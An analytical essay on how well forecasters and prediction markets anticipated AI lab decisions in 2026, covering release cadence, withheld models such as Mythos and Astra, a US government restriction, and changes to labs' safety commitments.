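All of these methods assume that the past pace still applies, but in 2026 it did not. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Its list of releases then shows GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. These last five launches were an average of 27 days apart. If launches arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 67% chance of at least one in any 30 days. The older gaps imply a less than 4% chance of a new main version number in the same period.

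A forecaster has to decide whether a question is about any new model or only a flagship before choosing a base rate. "Will OpenAI release a new model next month?" and "Will OpenAI release its next flagship next month?" used to be similar questions, but the first is now much more likely to resolve yes.

Using one kind of launch to predict the other can also mislead forecasters. Hari argued that no recent quick release had carried a new main number, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had both kept the 5. But that sample was only two launches. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record, which gives a 25% chance that the third launch would bring a new number. Hari also argued, correctly, that a gap of 13 months would be less than half of the previous one, but this did not rule out a new number.

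It isn't obvious how much the latest gap of 13 months should count in the base rate for GPT-7. The average of all four gaps is about 23 months, which implies a 42% chance of GPT-7 within a year of GPT-6, assuming a constant monthly chance. Using the latest gap alone gives 62%. The average is steadier, but most of it comes from a time when OpenAI was a much smaller company with fewer rivals. The latest gap reflects present conditions but could easily be a fluke. Most forecasters would choose an estimate between the two and then look for news about the model itself.

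Short release cycles make forecasting easier in one way, since they give forecasters more launches to learn from. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that in the week before GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, Polymarket traders raised the chance of an announcement by that day from 64% to 93%, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool. On 2 September, they gave an 85.5% chance that Astra would be out by the next day, and it was. Including GPT-5, traders correctly expected three launches in the final days before release. These examples only include launches that happened, though, and news sites are less likely to cover a week when traders expected a model and it didn't come out.

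### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Two models are too few to judge how skilled forecasters are. Metaculus has a longer record, and some years ago it reviewed all of its resolved questions on AI. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions, which drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions with a number or date as the answer, which drew 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users.

In its review, Metaculus scored both the community prediction and the "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with good records and then extremized the result. It used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for questions about numbers and dates. For a date question, the CRPS is equivalent to averaging the Brier scores of the forecast probabilities that the event will have happened by each possible date. Lower scores are better on both measures.

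| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Naive baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The community prediction beat a naive baseline by 17% on yes-or-no questions and by 44% on questions about numbers and dates. The baseline gives every yes-or-no question a 50% forecast and spreads probability evenly over the allowed range on the others. Extremizing the forecasts may have made them less accurate on numbers and dates. One of the review's authors said in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions of this kind, and that pushing its forecasts further made this worse.

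Metaculus wrote the review partly to answer a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were "near chance", which was based on a score of 0.237 for a narrower category of questions. Metaculus replied that the crowd scored 0.207 on the full set, and that even this understated the crowd's skill. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect to score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on its 64 questions, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Random probabilities would average 0.33.

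Metaculus is right that a score of 0.207 doesn't look like guessing. But its argument shows only that the crowd might have been well calibrated, and a forecaster who says 71% every time, and is right 71% of the time, also scores about 0.207. That is only a little help to someone who has to plan around a lab's decision. The evidence of skill is stronger for questions about numbers and dates, where Metaculus found less than a 0.1% chance that luck could bring the crowd down to the baseline. Metaculus was also evaluating its own forecasts, as one reader pointed out when asking for the data. The reader was referred to the site's public data feed and offered the code.

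Always answering 50% may also be too easy to beat. Vasco Grilo, an independent analyst, compared Metaculus with forecasts based on simple facts, such as how often past questions resolved yes. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* reports that this baseline scored 0.248 on AI questions, hardly better than always answering 50%, while Metaculus scored 0.160. Metaculus's lead over the baseline was smaller on AI than on the average topic.

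The review mixed company strategy with capabilities, funding, laws, export bans and hardware, and did not score release dates separately. The GPT-5 questions on Metaculus provide a little direct evidence. On the site's baseline scale, spreading probability evenly over the allowed dates scores 0, and a near-perfect forecast can score more than 100. The crowd scored 7.0 on the announcement question, 11.6 on the one about public availability, and −3.1 on the version that closed at the end of 2023, slightly worse than an even spread. These scores count against the view that good methods are enough at long range, but all three concern the same model.

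### Early or late

The two long-range errors ran in opposite directions, possibly because forecasters relied too heavily on recent experience. They made the GPT-5 forecasts during the excitement after ChatGPT, and the GPT-6 forecasts after a wait of more than two years. Distinguishing this from chance would require many more launches, and very few people forecast GPT-6.

The LessWrong writer jessicata collected public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI's progress, but warned that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be the optimists. Forecasts of capabilities also don't show how accurately people predict release dates, because a lab can ship a disappointing model on time or hold back a very strong one.

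Two statistical problems make the bias hard to measure. The first is that a forecaster's last median before a launch will nearly always be later than the launch, since a sensible forecaster doesn't predict a date that has already passed. The last medians for GPT-5 were five and seven days after its launch. *When will OpenAI make the GPT-4 model available for free ChatGPT users?* (TNTOutburst, 2023) had a last median of 10 June 2024, and free access came in mid-May. These small errors don't show whether forecasters generally expect releases too late.

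The other problem is that early releases are scored first. The GPT-6 question could have stayed open until January 2029, but it has already resolved because the model arrived quickly, while questions about slower models remain open. Looking only at resolved questions therefore overstates how often models launch earlier than forecasters expected. A fairer test would take every release question that opened in a given month, resolved or not, and compare the number of launches by a fixed date with the number forecasters expected by then.

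Whether a release was early also depends on whose forecast it is compared with. GPT-6 came out months before the Metaculus crowd expected, but on launch day Altman told Bloomberg TV that the model had taken OpenAI longer than it had hoped.

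## Withheld models and government restrictions

A forecast of a release date assumes that the lab will release the model once it is finished. In 2026, labs repeatedly held back finished models or gave them only to selected users, and the US government intervened twice. Few people had published forecasts of these decisions. Forecasters' clearest successes came after a restriction had begun, when they only had to predict how long it would last.

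### Mythos Preview

A data leak revealed Anthropic's Mythos model on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early users. From the next day, traders could bet on its release in Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic announced in the model's system card that, because of the large jump in capabilities, it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could use the model to strengthen their own defences.

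There is no known published forecast of this decision. The early questions presupposed a normal launch. Manifold's *Which of the following will be true about the rumored “Claude Mythos”?* (2026) asked about the model's price, its name and whether it would require an expensive subscription. Its creator did not specify that limited access didn't count as a release until 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement.

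To predict the decision, a forecaster had to judge how far the lab trusted its safeguards as well as how capable the model was. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later that month, although it seemed only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses, while Anthropic restricted access to the whole model.

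Anthropic came to trust its safeguards sooner than traders expected. Around mid-May, Polymarket traders gave an 11% chance that the public would get Mythos by the end of June. On 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction, Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the general public, and Mythos 5 went to partners who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 blocks risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and usually passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic product manager told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company was releasing it because it felt more confident in these guardrails. (The 11% is not a clean miss, since that market required the Mythos name or confirmation that the model was the one in the leak.)

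### The Kalshi market on Mythos

Kalshi's market on Mythos shows how traders can be right about an event and still lose their bets. The market paid out if Anthropic released "a model called Mythos" to the public before a given date. Release through an expensive subscription counted as public, but a closed beta did not. ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026) and Hari's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) reproduce this rule with matching wording.

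The table combines prices from ClearMarket for 3 June, Octagon AI (2026) for 9 June and Hari for 1 September. The prices before the news on 9 June are each contract's closing price plus the amount it fell.

| Public release of a model called Mythos before | 3 June | 9 June, before the news | 9 June, after the news | 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | – | 61% | 1% | Settled No |
| 1 July 2026 | 21% | 74% | 3% | Settled No |
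| 1 August 2026 | 68% | 89% | 7% | Settled No |
| 1 September 2026 | 80% | 92% | 18% | Settled No |
| 1 October 2026 | 83% | 90% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 November 2026 | 94% | 92% | 18% | 13% |
| 1 December 2026 | 87% | 89% | 22% | 13% |
| 1 January 2027 | 89% | 92% | 28% | 25% |

Small differences between these prices mean little. On 3 June traders gave a release before November a higher chance than one before January, which is inconsistent because any release before November is also before January. But they had put only about $4,900 into the November contract. The high price for a 2026 release is better supported, since Solflare also showed it at 90% around 8 June.

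The price of the contract on a Mythos release before July rose from 27% to 38% on 4 June and from 42% to 60% on 6 June. By 7 June journalists and analysts were reporting that Anthropic would release Mythos publicly on 9 June. Anthropic released a model called Fable to the public that day but kept Mythos restricted. All eight contracts fell by at least 60 points.

Scoring the same prices against two different questions separates the error about the wording from the error about the event. On Kalshi's actual question, the prices just before the news get an average Brier score of 0.64 over the first four contracts, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If Kalshi had instead asked when the public would get any Mythos-class model, all four contracts would have paid out, and the same prices would have scored 0.06.

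The second score overstates the traders' skill, because the launch date had leaked by then. On 3 June only three of the four contracts had prices, and those three would have scored 0.26 on the easier question, no better than always answering 50%. Traders had given only a 21% chance of a release before July, and Fable 5 launched six days later. They were slow to see the launch coming, and once they did, they paid too little attention to the name. Because all four contracts concern the same launch, the mistake about the name should be counted only once.

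Traders had some warning that the public model might not be called Mythos. Manifold's *What will "Mythos-class" model be called?* (2026) put the chance of that name at 77%, compared with 68% in the Manifold question from March and 59% in Manifold's *Will "Mythos-class" model be called Mythos?* (2026). Even if a public launch was certain, a 77% chance of the right name would justify a Kalshi price of at most 77%, but traders paid 92%. The exact gap is uncertain because the Manifold prices are undated and come from between 11 and 39 people betting play money. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) also records that observers had spotted the name "claude-fable-5" in model listings in early June, while Kalshi's prices were still rising. Traders couldn't be sure that Fable was the public version of Mythos, but the listings were a reason for doubt.

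On Polymarket, a later version of the question counted any model that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class". Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, shows the contract for a release by 9 June at 100%, with $1.21 million traded. The same forecast about Anthropic could therefore win on one exchange and lose on the other. Some Kalshi traders complained that the distinction was semantic and the enforcement arbitrary, but Kalshi's rule had always required the name.

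The wording also combined two questions, whether the public would get Mythos-level help with coding and whether it would get Mythos-level hacking tools. A business waiting for the coding help could have correctly planned around the 92% forecast. The same forecast would have badly misled someone worried about the hacking tools. Anthropic kept the version with fewer safeguards restricted, so the No settlement was closer to the truth on that question.

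By September traders were distinguishing between the launch of a Mythos-class model and the use of the Mythos name. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners on 1 September. Kalshi had opened a second market on the next Mythos-class model under either name, and it paid out that afternoon. In the original market, the price of a release before 2027 swung between 13% and 39% within an hour, then settled at a quoted 15% to 24%. Hari got a similar figure by estimating the launch and the name separately. He multiplied an 85% chance of another Mythos-class launch by the end of the year by a one-in-four chance that the public version would carry the Mythos name, which gives about 21%. The one in four was a guess, but a forecaster who had done this calculation in early June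 would have seen how much the 92% depended on the name.

### Model 2 and Astra

In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2, that it had no current plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Outside forecasters could not have made predictions about Model 2 by name before the disclosure, but they could have asked the more general question of whether Anthropic would keep a model stronger than its best released one for internal use.

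That question would have needed a careful definition of "withheld model." Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of models that it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. If every such version counts as withheld, a lab withholds models all the time and the forecast is trivial. If the term covers only models that the lab had planned to sell, Model 2 probably doesn't qualify.

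OpenAI did plan to sell Astra. It slowed the model's release in August because of its cyber capabilities and began the launch in September. Forecasts of GPT-6's release date can't show whether anyone expected this delay, because the model arrived months before the Metaculus crowd's median even with the delay. A forecaster could have predicted too late a date and still failed to anticipate the safety problem.

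These cases have raised the base rate for restricted releases. Before April 2026, there had been one comparable decision in about seven years. Between 7 April and 3 September, Anthropic and OpenAI limited initial access to five models: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, Mythos 5.1 and Astra. Three of these are successive versions of Mythos released under the same arrangement, so the five releases are weaker evidence than five separate decisions would be. Even so, a forecaster who used the old rate in September would have badly underestimated the chance of another restricted release. For a new top model from either lab, it is now harder to predict who will get access first and how long everyone else will wait than whether access will be restricted.

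### LEAP's forecast of government restrictions

Between 19 May and 10 June, the ninth LEAP survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028.

Panellists drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Those who expected an early government restriction took the decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, so governments would soon have to act. They thought the EU was most likely to act first, using enforcement powers under Article 93 of its AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments have less need to act when companies voluntarily hold back dangerous models. They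 also thought governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a product, and seldom block its release.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The order gives some support to the forecasters who expected late restrictions, since it applied to models already in use. But they had also expected companies' own restraint to make government action unnecessary, and Anthropic's restraint with Mythos did not prevent the order.

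Spread evenly from the survey to the end of 2028, the panel's 25% comes to a little under 1% a month, so the June order would have been a big surprise to the median expert if it had counted. LEAP's forecast avoids a bad score only because the launch and the order were three days apart. The scoring is fair, but a reader who used the forecast to judge how soon the US government would interfere with a leading model would have been misled almost immediately.

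### The June directive

The events leading to the suspension took about a day. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026). At 5:21pm the next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone.

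An outsider could hardly have predicted the date of an order that depended on a private finding and a day of meetings. Its duration was easier to forecast. FutureSearch considered four explanations for the order and estimated, for each one, when Fable would come back to US users:

| Explanation | Probability | Median return date |
|---|---|---|
| Political leverage over Anthropic | 52% | 9 July |
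| A real worry about foreign access | 30% | 9 July |
| A sincere mistake | 10% | 3 July |
| A model too dangerous for anyone | 8% | 18 September |

Three of the explanations, which together had 92% of the probability, implied a return in early July, so FutureSearch didn't need to know which was right. Its overall median on 23 June was 9 July, and Fable returned on 1 July. On 24 June, Polymarket traders gave a 93% chance that US customers would have Fable back by the end of August, according to Orrery (2026).

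FutureSearch graded its own forecast and rated three of its four main predictions as good: the date, a negotiated compromise, and continued limits on Mythos, which came back on 26 June for about 100 vetted US organisations. It was clearly wrong about foreign users, who it thought would probably not regain Fable in 2026. They regained it on the same day as everyone else. FutureSearch had expected Anthropic to satisfy the government by checking customers' nationality, but Anthropic satisfied it with a new filter that blocked the reported workaround in more than 99% of cases. The forecast of the date was good but relied partly on the wrong mechanism, which scoring the date alone would not have revealed.

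The settlement may also make future restrictions harder to see. According to Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to coordinate its future launches with the government. If officials can ask for changes before a launch is public, they will have less need to issue orders, and a forecaster who counts orders will miss much of the government's influence.

### GPT-5.6 and the difference between a request and an order

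Officials had already made one such request before the settlement. On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The next day OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and on 9 July it released the model to the public.

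In its post on the survey, the institute said it would watch GPT-5.6 to see whether it met LEAP's criteria. It does not appear to have announced a ruling since. There is a good case for counting it, because the government acted before the launch on security grounds, and the public got the model about two weeks after the first partners. OpenAI also had reason to take the request seriously because Anthropic's models were still offline. But the institute described its criterion as a directive that restricts a release, and OpenAI received a request. No therefore seems the more natural answer under that wording, which would leave the question open.

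Two small Manifold markets show that a question's outcome can depend on this distinction. Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release due to demands* (2026) would have counted a delay made at the government's request. Its four traders gave that a 20% chance by the end of the year, after the order against Anthropic but before the news about GPT-5.6. If GPT-5.6 counts, their Brier score is 0.64. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* (2026) excluded any request that the company was legally free to refuse, so GPT-5.6 would not have settled it. Its five traders gave a 40% chance. With so few traders, neither price is worth much as a forecast, but the second question's rules addressed the ambiguity in advance.

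An official quoted in the first of these markets told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause its latest models, and sent the export-control letter when that failed. This seems to conflict with Axios' claim that the GPT-5.6 request was the first made before a launch, unless officials approached Anthropic only after Fable was out. Either way, the two cases suggest that an order is most likely when a company refuses a request. Someone forecasting a binding restriction therefore has to estimate both how likely officials are to object to a model and how likely the lab is to refuse. If officials object to half of all top models and labs refuse one time in ten, only 5% of top models will face an order, although the government will have influenced half of them.

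The LEAP panellists who forecast a late restriction predicted that voluntary compliance would take the place of an order. That happened with GPT-5.6, but the government had asked for the compliance, and the early-restriction forecasters could reasonably call that a restriction in practice. OpenAI itself treated the request as more than a courtesy. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* quotes the company's objection to making this kind of government access process "the long-term default".

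## Safety thresholds and commitments

Much of a lab's safety framework takes effect only when the lab declares that a model has reached a capability threshold, so forecasters have to predict both what the lab will declare and whether it will then keep its promises. The best evidence on how well they predict declarations is a survey with three scored questions, on which the median forecast did slightly worse than always answering 50%. Before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, few people had published a probability that a lab would keep its promises.

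### The AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Respondents could skip any question. Most found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter, according to the research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results.

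About 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Some respondents were experienced forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th. But most were junior, had chosen to take part, and already expected fast progress, so their medians are weak evidence of what domain experts in general expect.

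Four questions concerned OpenAI's risk ratings. Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before taking safeguards into account. Respondents estimated the chance that by the end of 2025 OpenAI would report a higher rating than it had given o1-preview, a 2024 model.

| Risk area | Rise in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
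|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Average | | | | **0.2575** |

(AI Digest's write-up swaps the starting ratings for cybersecurity and weapons, but the wording of its questions fits the ratings in the table. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no outcome because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.)

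The medians did very slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. But three questions are very little evidence. Even if the medians had been the correct probabilities and the three ratings independent, all three would have risen about 12% of the time. The ratings probably tend to rise together, because one stronger model can raise several of them, so three rises were probably more likely than that. If OpenAI had not raised the weapons rating, the same forecasts would have scored 0.12.

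In mid-2025, AI Digest expected to annul the weapons question because OpenAI's new framework tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI later listed it as a yes, and judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition of a high rating. The question was about what OpenAI would report, which isn't quite the same as what its model could do. Without this question, the average falls to 0.14, so whether the forecasters look skilled depends on how someone translated an old rating into a new framework.

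### Why the weapons forecast was too low

Forecasting a declaration requires estimating both the chance that a model will have the ability and the chance that the lab will then admit it. A respondent who put these at 50% and 60% would forecast 30%, the median for weapons. A respondent who gave the ability a 30% chance and was sure OpenAI would admit it would also forecast 30%. The medians alone don't show how respondents made their estimates.

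A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI found both kinds of doubt. Some respondents overestimated how reluctant labs would be to publish bad news. They argued that a lab would have a reason not to report evidence of dangerous abilities, because it would bring more scrutiny. Many made this argument about Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The median forecast for the best Cybench score was 62%, and the actual best was 82%. Epoch points out that reluctance can't explain much of the error on weapons, because OpenAI had the same motive to play down cybersecurity and autonomy, and respondents thought both of those ratings would probably rise.

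Respondents' larger mistake was underestimating how much models would help novices. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of a high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Many respondents argued that models couldn't help develop new kinds of threats, and Epoch thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to help novices much, and that help was enough to meet the definition.

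Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross the threshold for a higher weapons rating in the near future. Respondents could not have used this statement, but it shows that a lab will sometimes forecast a change in its own ratings.

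The error on Cybench may also have a simpler explanation than labs' motives. AI Digest had told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The ratings were also a weak test of labs' candour. OpenAI had raised its cybersecurity and autonomy ratings to medium by April 2025, but a medium rating required little of it, because only a high or critical rating called for safeguards on a released model. Respondents thought the weapons rating, the one that could require substantial work, was the least likely to rise.

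The rest of the survey is evidence about capabilities and their effects, and not about labs' decisions.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
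| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, and people with short and long AI timelines did about equally well on them. Late respondents account for part of the FrontierMath result, since OpenAI announced a score of 24% while the survey was still open. The revenue forecast was barely half the true figure. Someone could therefore forecast benchmark scores well and still misjudge what the labs would earn or declare.

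### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's policy used numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which set stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In April 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* put the chance of an announcement by the end of that year at 72%. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections the following month, and the traders' estimate then rose to only 89%.

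The remaining doubt was whether Anthropic's wording met the market's rules, which required the company to assert "without hedging" that one of its systems was ASL-3. Anthropic had switched on the protections as a precaution because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but it had not established that the risk was high. The 72% forecast has a squared error of 0.08 if the precaution counts as an announcement and 0.52 if it doesn't.

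Another market, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, had the same deadline and stood at 6% in January 2025, with only nine traders. Anthropic made no such announcement, so the squared gap between forecast and outcome is below 0.01. The question was easy, because the market's rules described ASL-4 as too far from existing systems to have a definition yet.

A lab that is unsure whether a model has crossed a safety threshold may prefer to add safeguards without clearly declaring that it has. Forecasters who care about safety in practice would do better to ask when the safeguards will start.

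### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's old policy tied declarations to much heavier obligations. Its pause commitment always had an exception, though, and GovAI traces how that exception widened. The first version let Anthropic loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was on course to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

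The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic remained committed to its existing ASL-3 protections. Two other measures became recommendations for the industry: protecting models against theft by state-backed hackers, and making a strong argument, when models reach the threshold for automated AI research, that catastrophic harm will not become much more likely. Anthropic had previously promised to make a similar argument itself.

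Anthropic promised more disclosure in place of the pause. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, and as "not hard commitments". Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

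Anthropic gave two main reasons. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a high threshold had been reached, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The second argument matters for forecasting because it implies that declarations become more likely when they have fewer consequences. A base rate of declarations under the old policy would then be too low for the new one.

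Critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka's view that Anthropic was right to drop it but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Habryka also recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss criticism and recruit people who cared about safety. Mowshowitz himself objects that the old policy allowed Anthropic to cross a threshold when a rival had done so first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross. He adds in a follow-up that nothing in the new policy would prevent the release of a dangerous model.

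Anthropic's staff gave different replies. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. Evan Hubinger had told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He later said he had meant that the text was clear, not that it would never change. Drake Thomas conceded that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements about it, had made the commitments sound firmer than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

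GovAI's researchers came to view Anthropic's new policy more favourably as they studied it. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They preferred an openly weaker policy to a strict one that Anthropic would not follow.

The dispute affects how to write a forecasting question. Because Anthropic changed its rules before it had to break them, "Will Anthropic violate its policy?" and "Will the pause commitment still be in force in March 2026?" would both have resolved no. Someone who trusted the company would have expected a yes to the second.

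### Who saw it coming

The closest thing to a scored forecast is a Manifold market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause*. Habryka opened it in October 2023 after an argument with Hubinger, who thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. A pause counted only if scaling stopped for at least a month. Traders put the chance at 21% in February 2025 and 11% in October. After the new policy came out, Mowshowitz found the price at about 0%.

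Habryka had said early on that he would resolve the market as "no" if Anthropic replaced the commitments with ones that weren't strictly stronger. On that basis, the February forecast has a squared error of 0.04 and the October forecast has a squared error of 0.01. These are good scores, but anyone who thought that fast-growing companies rarely stop would naturally have answered "no".

The low price also doesn't show that traders expected Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. A trader could have bet on no because they thought Anthropic might finish its security work in time and never need to pause. A separate market on whether the commitment would survive until 2026 or 2027 would have distinguished between these expectations.

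Another weakness of the rules was that even a brief pause would count as a yes. One commenter thought Anthropic might stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and then carry on, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at only about 5%.

Habryka's own prediction was more specific. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that no company could protect its models against state-backed hackers in the time available, and that Anthropic would change this requirement before it had to meet it. Anthropic did so. His prediction is better evidence of foresight than general cynicism about companies, because it identified which promise would fail and why. But he recounted it after the event and without a probability, so it has no Brier score. In November 2025, Mikhail Samin published an essay that called Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The essay's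 date is an advantage, but calling a company untrustworthy doesn't forecast a particular event.

By the end of August 2025, Anthropic had made one whole-number revision to its policy in about 23 months. That base rate implied about a 23% chance of another within six months, and Anthropic made one just before the six months ended. A forecaster who expected a revision would still have had to predict what Anthropic would remove.

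Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a question copied from Metaculus, would have resolved yes for a safety pause of any length before 2026, provided that it covered all training runs above a certain size. OpenAI's two-week pause came in August 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. It would have surprised a forecaster who had concluded from 2025 that labs never pause, although it was much more limited than the open-ended halt that critics had in mind.

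### How often labs keep their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies began signing eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025), the broadest count of kept promises, scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

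These percentages measure what companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero, and security is the area where withholding information is easiest to justify. The companies also set no deadlines for most of their promises. The average is therefore not a 50% base rate for whether a lab will keep its word. The study better supports the narrower forecast that outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a lab has complied.

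The promises in labs' own frameworks are more specific, but there are few clear cases of labs keeping or breaking them. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place, and it published a Risk Report in August 2026, about six months after it promised to produce such reports regularly. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, which fits its promise to have safeguards while it develops a critical model. However, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and its promise to defend against state-backed theft.

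So far, these labs have kept promises that they could meet with months of work or a short delay, and Anthropic rewrote the ones that might have stopped it for years. This fits Holden Karnofsky's view that the size of the burden matters, and counts somewhat against the view that labs' promises are worth almost nothing. The evidence is thin, with only a handful of well-known cases from two companies. Cynics could also say that a two-week delay or a published report is too small a burden to test whether a company keeps its promises.

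### Anthropic's November statement

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier versions, which gave careful readers some notice of the declaration. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

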